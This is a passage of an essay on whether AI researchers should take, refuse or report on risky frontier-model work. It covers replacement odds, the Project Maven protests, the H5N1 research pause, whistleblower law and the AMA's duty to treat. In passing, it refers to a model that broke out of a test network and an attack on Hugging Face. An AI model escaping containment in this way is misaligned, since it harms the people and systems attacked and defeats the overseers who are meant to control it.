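Suppose, with invented figures, that a researcher and her replacement would each add 10 points of risk, but she would remove 4 and the replacement only 1. If *r* is the probability that the company would find a replacement, her taking the post changes the risk by 6 − 9*r* points. It lowers the risk by 2.1 points if *r* is 90 per cent, and raises it by 1.5 points if *r* is 50 per cent. Taking the post lowers the risk only when *r* is above 2/3.

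| Invented case | *a*, *m* | *a′*, *m′* | Change if she takes the post | When taking it lowers the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More careful than her replacement | 10, 4 | 10, 1 | 6 − 9*r* | *r* above 0.67 |
| Only slightly more careful | 10, 2 | 10, 1 | 8 − 9*r* | *r* above 0.89 |
| No more careful | 10, 1 | 10, 1 | 9 − 9*r* | Never |
| Replacement is a zealot | 10, 4 | 14, 1 | 6 − 13*r* | *r* above 0.46 |
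| Safety researcher with an equally good replacement | 1, 4 | 1, 4 | −3 + 3*r* | Whenever *r* is below 1 |

The result depends heavily on how much good the researcher thinks she would do. If she believes she would remove 4 points but would actually remove 2, she will take posts she should decline whenever *r* is between 0.67 and 0.89. This mistake is easy to make because people tend to overestimate how ethical they are.

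If a researcher's work would add more risk than it removes, and her replacement would do the work in the same way, she cannot lower the risk by taking the post. At best she leaves it unchanged, if the company is certain to find someone else. In that case, "someone else will do it" may excuse her for taking the post, but it gives her no positive reason to take it.

The same consideration weakens the case for taking a safety job. If an equally good person would certainly fill the post, a safety researcher who joins removes no risk that the company wouldn't have removed anyway. If Karim argues that the company would easily replace Ines, he can't just assume that nobody else could do his job. He might be right, because fewer people may be able to do it, but he would need evidence about who else applied.

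Ines's choice about Monday is simpler. A colleague can start the same run with the same plan, so *r* is close to 1 and her refusal alone changes almost nothing. Similarly, when McDonald refused to sign the launch recommendation at Thiokol, a vice-president signed it instead.

### What the calculation leaves out

The formula leaves out what Ines's colleagues learn from her refusal. The person who starts the run in her place will probably ask why she wouldn't, and may then read the plan more carefully. If she had started it quietly, he would have had no reason to think about the hospital. Colleagues also learn from what she agrees to do. If a team's most cautious member keeps helping with runs she thinks are reckless, the others may reasonably infer that she doesn't think them very reckless.

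The argument that one person's refusal changes nothing also leaves out the effect on public opinion. A well-known researcher improves a company's reputation somewhat by joining it and harms it somewhat by leaving in protest. A researcher who is unknown outside the company has little effect either way.

The value of *r* depends on what other people choose, and they may reason as Ines does. Suppose twenty researchers who fear frontier AI each believe that one of the others will take a certain job if she declines it. All twenty apply, and the company can pick the best of them. Had they all declined, it might have had to hire someone less able or leave the post empty. Each was right that the company could replace her, but only because the others thought so too. Ines therefore has a reason to talk to her colleagues before she decides, but much less reason to act as if she were deciding for strangers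 at another company who don't share her worries.

Making this argument publicly creates a related problem for consequentialists. Lecture notes on Glover, in Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021), describe the fear that people would use specious arguments about making no difference to rationalise terrible behaviour. A worried researcher who says publicly that she took a pretraining job to keep it from someone worse gives less scrupulous applicants the same excuse. Glover accepted that a consequentialist might sometimes have to keep her reasons secret, which is hard to reconcile with the openness people expect from safety researchers.

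The formula's largest omission is a limit on what a person may do herself. If a police force is certain to hire a torturer, then under the formula a slightly less cruel man should apply. Most people think he must not, even if the man hired instead would be crueler. If building frontier AI is wrong in the way that torture is wrong, the calculation is irrelevant. If it is wrong only because it is too risky, it is hard to see why someone who would lower the risk should stay away. This is probably why people who agree on every number in the formula can still disagree about whether to take the job.

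### Project Maven

The Google employees who objected to Project Maven in 2018 got better results than most objectors. Thousands signed a letter of protest, and about a dozen resigned. In June, Google's head of cloud computing told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it expired the following year. A week later, Google published AI principles that included a pledge not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms.

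The Pentagon's Project Maven continued without Google. Other companies took up the work, including Palantir, which in 2024 won a contract worth up to $480 million for a system that grew out of Maven. Whether the employees' refusal succeeded therefore depends on their aim. It kept Google out of drone warfare for several years, but did little more than delay the use of AI in it.

In February 2025 Google removed the pledge about weapons and surveillance from its principles, after six years and eight months. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and a colleague explained that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. By then employees had less influence. In April 2024 Google had dismissed 28 people within days of a sit-in against a contract with the Israeli government, and more soon afterwards.

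The early success came partly because many employees protested and partly because Google had little to lose. Its revenue in 2018 was more than $130 billion, so it could easily give up a small contract to keep engineers whom its competitors wanted to hire. A company whose whole business is frontier AI couldn't give up training models as easily, even if thousands of its staff signed a letter.

### The pause on bird flu research

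In 2011 Ron Fouchier's laboratory in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin each altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. More than half of the people with confirmed H5N1 infections had died, though the virus very rarely spread between people. Critics feared that an altered strain could escape or that someone could copy it from the published methods.

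In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced that they would stop such experiments for 60 days to give governments and the public time to discuss them. They kept extending the pause and ended it a year later. Fouchier's and Kawaoka's teams both published their results during the pause.

The flu researchers who agreed to pause their work in 2012 were the people most likely to replace one another, as were the biologists who paused before Asilomar. If only one flu researcher had stopped, very little would have changed. When everyone who could do the work signs an agreement to stop, the chance that someone else will do it is close to zero while the agreement holds.

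The pause gave governments time to act, though critics could fairly say that the 39 gave up little, since the two most alarming experiments were already finished. In early 2013 the United States introduced a special review for proposals to do this kind of work with H5N1. In October 2014 it withheld new funding for a wider class of experiments that might make flu and two other kinds of virus more dangerous. That restriction lasted three years and didn't depend on researchers agreeing to it.

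### How many researchers would refuse

Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 524 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. The respondents overwhelmingly opposed colleagues working on lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. They objected much less to other military uses, especially logistics software. In a smaller survey of American AI professionals, published in 2020 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, only about a quarter felt negative about working on projects funded by the Defense Department.

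Both surveys are several years old and concern military work, so they don't measure how many people would now refuse to train a frontier model. Respondents also risked nothing by answering, so the number who would give up a salary is probably lower.

Even widespread opposition may leave a post easy to fill, because the employer needs only one person to agree, as with the five engineers asked to sign an unsafe design. If a company can approach ten qualified people and each independently has a 60 per cent chance of refusing, the chance that at least one accepts is 99.4 per cent. If each has a 90 per cent chance of refusing, it falls to 65 per cent, just below the two-thirds threshold at which the worried researcher in the first illustration should start declining. A company therefore has trouble hiring only if opposition is close to unanimous, or if the people who object include most of the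 few who can do the work.

### What happens to people who report a danger

If Ines refuses to start the run, a colleague can start it in her place, but he can't take back what she has told the safety team or a regulator. Telling them may therefore change more than refusing does, though it may also be worse for her.

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed about 17 per cent of them, more than the companies' auditors did. Of the employees whose names became public, 82 per cent said they had been fired, quit under pressure or had their duties changed significantly. These people had publicly accused large companies of serious fraud, so their experience is a poor guide to what happens to someone who emails a concern to the head of security.

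Surveys of ordinary employees give lower figures, but these vary widely from year to year. Among Americans who told the Ethics & Compliance Initiative that they had reported misconduct at work, 22 per cent said they had suffered retaliation in the 2013 survey, 44 per cent in 2017 and 79 per cent in 2020. Employers can hardly have become that much more vindictive in seven years, so the figures probably depend heavily on the survey's questions and on what people counted as retaliation, from a cold shoulder to dismissal. Still, they suggest that retaliation is common enough for Karim to plan for it.

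Evidence also suggests that reporting inside a company does some good. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, compared American companies by how much their staff used internal hotlines. Those with more reports later faced fewer lawsuits and paid smaller settlements. This result counts against the idea that a manager should worry when people complain, although well-run companies may simply attract more reports.

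### The right to warn

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, although he stood to lose nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned. According to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), OpenAI backed down after the press reported the story. Nobody else could sign the promise for him, so he remained free to criticise the company even if other people signed.

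That June he and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns. Ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help, because those protect people who report a crime or other violation, and much of what worried them was legal. They asked AI companies to make four commitments:

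- not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish critics by withholding money they have earned;
- to set up an anonymous way of raising concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body;
- to let staff discuss risks in public as long as they protect trade secrets;
- not to retaliate against people who disclose confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

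The last request is the most contentious because it would leave an employee to judge when the other channels had failed. A company might be more willing to accept it if an independent body made that judgment.

### Legal protection in late 2026

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It forbids frontier developers from silencing or punishing employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents when those employees disclose a danger. Karim is therefore almost certainly covered, but Ines may not be.

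The danger must come from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Sayidali and colleagues consider that threshold too high. An attack on one hospital might not reach it. The law also protects these employees when they report that the company has broken SB 53, for instance by making a false statement about catastrophic risk. They may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager, but the law doesn't mention journalists.

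Employees often can't prove why a company dismissed them. Sayidali and colleagues mention a safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objection to a product launch. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies, and outsiders can't easily tell who is right. Under SB 53, an employee only has to show that her disclosure contributed to her dismissal. The company must then produce clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

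These protections cover reporting a danger, but Ines may also want protection for refusing. An older section of California's labour code forbids employers from punishing anyone who refuses to take part in breaking a law. If Monday's run is legal, that section doesn't help her. If she counts as covered staff, she would have some protection for reporting the danger to the attorney general, but she could still lose her job for not starting the run.

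The European Union's whistleblower directive covers more people, protecting anyone who learns of a breach through work, including contractors, job applicants and former staff. Since August 2026 it has applied to breaches of the EU's AI Act. That act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, so an employee who reports that her company skipped the assessment is reporting a breach. She may go straight to the authorities, and she stays protected if she goes to the press after they fail to act in time, or when the public is in imminent danger. It is much less clear what the directive does for someone who works for an American company in San Francisco.

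| | California | European Union | US federal law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection specific to AI | In force since January 2026 | In force since August 2026 | None; bills pending |
| Who is covered | Staff who handle the risk of critical safety incidents | Anyone who learns of a breach through work | The main bill would cover current and former employees and contractors |
| What they may disclose | Catastrophic dangers and violations of SB 53 | Breaches of the AI Act | The bill would cover security flaws, violations and substantial, specific dangers |

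Federal law protects private employees only when they report particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as misleading investors. Sayidali and colleagues write that it is unclear whether any federal law would have protected an OpenAI employee who had foreseen the attack on Hugging Face and warned the government. Most state laws, though not New York's, cover only reports of illegal conduct.

Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would fill much of this gap. It would protect people who report what they reasonably believe to be a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that Grassley tried in late September to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator can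 block, and that it was still pending in early November.

Grassley and Senator Chris Coons had also proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The House passed its own version of the bill, but the Senate had not begun debate by early November because a vote to start had failed in July, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. Defense Daily's *Kaine* shows that the bill remained unresolved later in November. If Congress doesn't act before its term ends in January, the sponsors will have to start again in a new Congress. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats will then control both chambers.

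Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI* describes a third proposal, a June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act, which would protect whistleblowers but also override state rules on AI development for three years. Depending on the final wording, Karim could gain federal protection but lose some of the protection California gives him now.

Grassley's bill would help Ines more than SB 53 does, since it doesn't require a catastrophe or limit protection to safety staff. She would still have to persuade a court that she reasonably believed the danger to the hospital was substantial and specific. The danger is specific because she can name the run and the systems at risk. She and her manager already disagree about whether one chance in a thousand is substantial.

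## Whether the terms can be renegotiated with society

Neither Ines nor her manager works at the hospital that Monday's run could damage. If researchers and society have a bargain, the public should have some say in how much risk researchers may impose on others and how much they must accept themselves. The kind of bargain determines whether either side can change the terms.

### Three kinds of contract

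Philosophers who write about social contracts have appealed to three kinds of agreement: historical, implied and hypothetical. A builder who bills you for repairing your roof could appeal to the same three. He might show you a contract you signed. If he has none, he might point out that you watched him work for a week and never objected, or say that any sensible person with a leaking roof would have agreed to the price.

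A signed contract changes only when both sides agree, unless it lets one side change it alone. You can end an implied agreement by telling the builder to stop, although you may owe him for the work he has done. A hypothetical agreement hardly binds you, and the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin denied that it was a contract. But it is a useful test of fairness, because if no sensible owner would have accepted the price, the builder is overcharging. The terms of a hypothetical agreement also change whenever the facts do, and no one has to agree to the change.

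Implied consent requires a real chance to refuse. In 1748 David Hume considered the claim that people consent to their government by staying in the country. He compared them to a man carried onto a ship while asleep, who can leave only by jumping into the sea. People who haven't objected to frontier AI are in a similar position, since they can't move anywhere out of a dangerous model's reach.

### The doctors' promise about epidemics

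Medicine is the best test of whether a profession can change its terms, because American doctors wrote theirs down in a code of ethics when they founded the American Medical Association (AMA) in 1847. According to *AMA Code of Medical Ethics* (2017), an article in the *Delaware Medical Journal*, no earlier code had taken the form of an explicit social contract. Under the code, doctors had to face the danger in an epidemic "even at the jeopardy of their own lives." The public owed them respect, help with medical education and some effort to tell trained doctors from quacks. Patients had to follow prescriptions promptly and, when they could, send for the doctor in the morning.

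The delegates were doctors and no patient had agreed to the code, so a man who sent for his doctor in the afternoon broke no promise. Something like an implied agreement may still have grown out of the code. Huber and Wynia, in *When pestilence prevails physician responsibilities in epidemics* (2004), trace how the duty to treat took hold once doctors recognised the risk of infection, a professional body promoted the duty and the public came to rely on it. Reliance can create an obligation without an explicit agreement, because a town that expects its doctors to stay in an epidemic has no reason to find anyone else to treat the sick.

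The AMA weakened the promise in stages. *Right to Choose Patients and Duty Not to Neglect* (Lagay, 2001) describes how the AMA added in 1912 that doctors were free to choose their patients except in emergencies. An AMA pamphlet from the 1930s explained that this freedom set doctors apart from railways, which had to carry any paying passenger. The epidemic clause stayed in the code and applied during the 1918 influenza pandemic. In 1957 the AMA replaced the code's 48 sections with ten short principles that left out anything likely to become outdated. *On pandemics and the duty to care* (Ruderman, Tracy and colleagues, 2006) dates the end of the clause to the 1970s, so it probably survived for a while in supplementary guidance. Canadian doctors adopted the same clause in 1922 and had dropped it by 1926.

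The deletion most likely happened because doctors no longer expected epidemics. In *Ethics during epidemics*, Wynia says that in the early twentieth century more than a fifth of each year's medical class caught active tuberculosis, and some of them died. By the 1970s and 1980s, some medical leaders thought epidemics were disappearing. Ruderman and colleagues mention another explanation, that doctors retreated from the duty as governments and companies interfered more in their work. If the first explanation is right, the AMA changed its wording without deciding that doctors could abandon patients in the next epidemic.

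When AIDS arrived, doctors disagreed about whether they had to treat people who had it. The AMA responded that a doctor may not refuse a patient he is competent to treat solely because the patient has HIV. This rule is narrower than the 1847 promise, since it forbids only one reason for refusing and doesn't mention the doctor's own life. On 4 December 2001, less than three months after the attacks of 11 September, the AMA adopted an oath called the *Declaration of Professional Responsibility*, which it published as *Medicine's social contract with humanity*. Doctors who take the oath promise to use their skills when needed, "though doing so may put us at risk."

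In 2004 the AMA restored a fuller duty. Its policy, reprinted in the AMA's *Physicians’ Responsibilities in Disaster Response & Preparedness* (2022), requires doctors to provide urgent care in disasters even at greater than usual risk to their lives, but also to consider whether they will still be available to treat patients later. The new duty covers more kinds of emergency than the old one but requires less of doctors in each.

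The AMA's ethics council defended the 2004 policy mainly by citing four things that strengthen anyone's duty to help: how badly people need help, how close the helper is, what she can do, and how few others could do it. It did not claim that doctors had once promised to face epidemics. A defender of the minimal view could accept all four. The council also discussed the idea that professionals accept the known risks of their work. On this reasoning, doctors who helped in September 2001 went beyond their duty because they faced unknown dangers, but similar conduct was becoming part of the job as doctors learned what to expect. AI researchers may be going through the same change. Now that a model has broken out of a test network, it is hard to say that carefully checking one goes beyond a researcher's duty, though it might have seemed to before.

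After Covid, the AMA's delegates asked the council to reconsider how much risk a doctor must take. In *Pandemic Ethics and the Duty of Care* (2022), the council observed that the 1847 code had set out obligations on all sides, while later editions concentrated on what doctors owed. It listed things that hospitals owe their staff, such as protective equipment and tolerable shifts, but concluded that a doctor's duty to treat "ultimately overrides the failure of institutions or society." That is hard to reconcile with a contract, since a builder may stop work if the customer stops paying. Kirsch argued similarly that society had released health workers from their duty by leaving them without masks. The council could reject that argument because it based the duty on doctors' loyalty to their patients, who weren't responsible for the lack of masks.

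The amendment that delegates adopted in November 2022 is a little less strict. It states that the duty is "foundational to the profession of medicine but is not absolute" (quoted in Smith, *What is physicians' duty to treat during pandemics?*). In exceptional circumstances, a doctor with a pressing duty to her family may limit her part in the work, provided the hospital has found another way to treat the patients.

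The profession therefore changed the wording of its duty and the duty itself at different times. The people who dropped the clause in the 1970s probably thought it was no longer useful. By 2003, though, surveyed American doctors were almost evenly split over whether they had the duty. During the SARS outbreak that year, hospitals dismissed some staff who failed to report for work, and Ruderman and colleagues note that volunteers faced most of the danger. According to Davis, a professional duty weakens when members can no longer count on one another to fulfill it, so the change in wording may have helped to change the duty. Later statements restored the duty with limits that the doctors of 1847 had not included.

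This history suggests that a profession can promise more than it owes without the public's agreement. In 2004, the AMA extended its duty from epidemics to all disasters. Green describes another extension from the same year, in which the AMA took a rule about weighing the risks of animal-to-human transplants and applied it to all research. A profession has less freedom to withdraw a promise that people rely on. Under the AMA's rules, a doctor may leave a patient only after giving enough notice for the patient to find another doctor. A profession that no longer wanted to treat people in epidemics would owe the public similar notice, so that the government could train and pay someone else.

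### The bargain over public money for science

Scientists have also talked about a social contract, but theirs is mostly about public funding. In July 1945 Vannevar Bush, who had directed American wartime research, sent President Truman a report, "Science, the Endless Frontier". He proposed that the government pay for basic research and leave scientists free to choose their subjects, and he expected this to bring better health, more jobs and a stronger defence. Later writers called the arrangement that grew out of his report a social contract, though Bush did not.

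Elected politicians have bargained over some of the terms before. In 1947 Truman vetoed a bill to create a national science foundation because the scientists in charge would not have answered to him. Three years later Congress created the National Science Foundation, with a director whom the president appoints.

Scientists later began to doubt that the arrangement would last. Sigma Xi's *Science Must Put Its House in Order, Ethics Forum Participants Conclude* summarises a 1993 meeting of more than 450 scientists, engineers and others, held after several well-known cases of research misconduct. George Bugliarello, who gave the main speech, said the world was questioning the "old compacts" between science and the rest of society. Chauncey Starr, a former head of an electricity research institute, told the meeting that science should earn its support by contributing to national needs and was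 not an entitlement programme for scientists.

In 1998 the ecologist Jane Lubchenco called for a new social contract, under which scientists would devote themselves to society's most urgent problems in return for public funding. The following year Michael Gibbons, who studied science policy, wanted society to be able to see how scientists produce knowledge and to take part in producing it. Both proposals were reasonable, but like the AMA's code they were drafted by one side, and neither Lubchenco nor Gibbons could commit other scientists, let alone the public, to the terms.

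The political scientist David Guston proposed in 2000 retiring the idea of a social contract for science. He argued that the American government had once trusted scientists to be honest and productive without much supervision, but from about 1980 it began to check that they were. For example, it set up offices to deal with misconduct and passed laws to help universities turn discoveries into products. Officials and scientists worked out these rules piece by piece, without having to renegotiate a contract first.

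Guston's doubt applies even more strongly to AI. Frontier developers get most of their money from investors and customers, so the public can't change their behaviour by withholding grants. It can still refuse them permission by electing people who pass a law. Talk of renegotiation may therefore be misleading, because it suggests that the companies have to agree. A city may consult hotel owners when it tightens its fire code, but it doesn't need their consent. The idea of a bargain is more useful for promises that go beyond the law, since it reminds people to ask what a company has offered and whether anyone is relying on it.

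### Why individual consent fails as a standard

Ines can't rely on permission from the people she puts at risk instead of a contract with society, because she can't tell whom to ask. A surgeon knows which patient must give informed consent, which means that the patient understands the operation and is free to decline it. Ines is worried about one hospital's systems, but a model that broke out might attack others she has never heard of.

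Häggström thinks the medical standard would fail even if a researcher could ask everyone. He cites the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who saw a dilemma in extending informed consent to large projects. If each affected person has a veto, hardly any large project will go ahead. Suppose a dam affects 10,000 people, and each of them independently has a 99.9 per cent chance of agreeing to it. The chance that they all agree is about 1 in 22,000. If people have no veto, those who object will get the dam anyway. Hansson won't call that informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out".

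A veto also protects only some of the people affected. A patient who declines surgery decides mainly for herself, but a person who vetoed Ines's training run would decide for everyone the model might help, and those people could not veto the delay. The patients who needed isotopes from Chalk River likewise had no veto when Keen kept the reactor closed.

Hansson proposed elsewhere that people may expose someone to a risk if it belongs to a fair system of risk-taking that works to her advantage, which wouldn't allow companies to impose whatever risks they like. Driving is a good example because drivers endanger one another but nearly everyone benefits from the roads. Frontier AI is harder to defend in this way. A catastrophe that killed everyone would kill a farmer in Malawi along with the shareholders, but the shareholders would have received far more of the profits beforehand.

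### What collective consent would need

If individual consent is impossible, the public could still decide as a group. In November 1978 Austrians voted on whether to start up the completed nuclear power station at Zwentendorf. The opponents won by about 30,000 votes out of more than three million, and the plant never opened. People who wanted the electricity didn't get it, and if the vote had gone the other way, people who feared an accident would have had to live beside a reactor. But both groups had a say on a clear question, and the government accepted the result.

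Häggström thinks AI companies would need this kind of democratic consent even if nothing catastrophic happened, because their plans would disrupt every part of the job market and transform society. He asks for elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed about it, but when he wrote in August 2025, he saw neither condition being met.

An ordinary election is an imprecise way to give such consent. A voter may agree with one candidate about AI and with the other about hospitals, and her vote doesn't show which issue decided it. A referendum avoids that problem, but someone has to reduce a complicated choice to a yes-or-no question. National votes also leave out most of the people a global catastrophe could kill. An American election on whether to build superintelligence, for example, would include only about 4 per cent of the world's population. Collective consent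 to a global risk would require governments to agree, and some of those governments wouldn't represent their people.

The voters would also depend on researchers, because much of the evidence about frontier models is inside the companies. If Karim signed a form that left out the deleted logs, voters who relied on it would be agreeing to something they didn't understand. Researchers can't consent for the public, and hiding what they know would make the public's own consent impossible in any real sense. That gives them a strong reason to be honest even if no profession ever had a contract with society.

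### Four attempts to reset the terms for AI

In 2025 and 2026, people inside and outside the AI companies tried four times to change the terms on which companies build frontier AI.

| Attempt | Who speaks for the public | What binds anyone |
|---|---|---|
| Statement on superintelligence, October 2025 | Whoever signs it, with a say for the wider public later | Nothing unless governments act on it |
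| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | Employees | Nothing, since they can't commit their employers |
| Amodei's essay, September 2026 | The head of one company | Promises by Anthropic and OpenAI |
| White House accord, September 2026 | The US president | The word of six companies |

The superintelligence statement, which Carlsmith hadn't signed, calls for a ban that could be lifted only with scientific consensus on safety and "strong public buy-in", so scientists and the public would each have a veto. This avoids much of Hansson's dilemma, because a worried public could stop the project but a single objector couldn't. The signatories speak only for themselves, but they want everyone else to be included in the decision.

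Carlsmith was unsure about the second condition, especially if it demands more than ordinary democratic decision-making. Suppose scientists agree that a superintelligent system is safe and an elected parliament approves it, but only 45 per cent of the public wants it. The system would probably still be forbidden under the statement. Requiring this much public support would be odd for most inventions. Video recorders, for example, went on sale without a vote, and people who disliked them could do without one. But everyone would have to live in a society transformed by superintelligence. The second condition is therefore easier to defend for superintelligence than for inventions in general, though its supporters still need to say how much support is enough and who would measure it.

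"Pacing the Frontier" comes from employees who know more about frontier models than most of the public does, but the public didn't choose them as its representatives. An open letter puts pressure on a company but can't commit it to anything. Employees can commit themselves, as Berg and his colleagues did when they postponed their own experiments. If most of the people able to train a frontier model promised to stop under stated conditions, they could directly affect the pace of development. They could make that promise without society's permission, because nobody has a right to make them build superintelligence.

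Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier" on 12 September 2026, four days after Coxon announced his resignation. He proposed three steps: letting outside evaluators work inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and getting countries to cooperate. Anthropic committed to the first, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it. This lets outsiders see more of what the companies do, but how much it protects the public depends on who chooses the evaluators, whether they may publish their findings, and whether they can stop a training run.

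Companies can't take Amodei's other two steps by themselves. Competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products, so they might need a government's permission to agree on a pace, and only governments can make a treaty. The first step is a voluntary promise, which a company can withdraw. Earlier that year, Anthropic had dropped its commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally. By the standard that applies to a doctor leaving a patient, a company that wanted to remove its evaluators should first give the public time to arrange another safeguard, but its promise doesn't require this.

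Of the four attempts, only the White House accord of 29 September involved an elected official. President Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. These measures might make a company more careful about how it builds superintelligence, but they don't let the public decide whether it should. Trump also represents only Americans, and American voters had no chance to consider the accord before he signed it.

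Trump called the accord morally binding. He was right in the sense that people ought to keep their word, but the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Doctors started from much the same position. The AMA's founders wrote in 1847 that a careless doctor faced "no tribunal other than his own conscience", and licensing boards and courts later came to enforce some of the profession's standards. The Congress that Americans elected in November 2026 could likewise turn parts of the accord into law without the companies' agreement. Even before then, Ines could send an auditor her estimate of the danger to the hospital, though he might have no power to stop the run.
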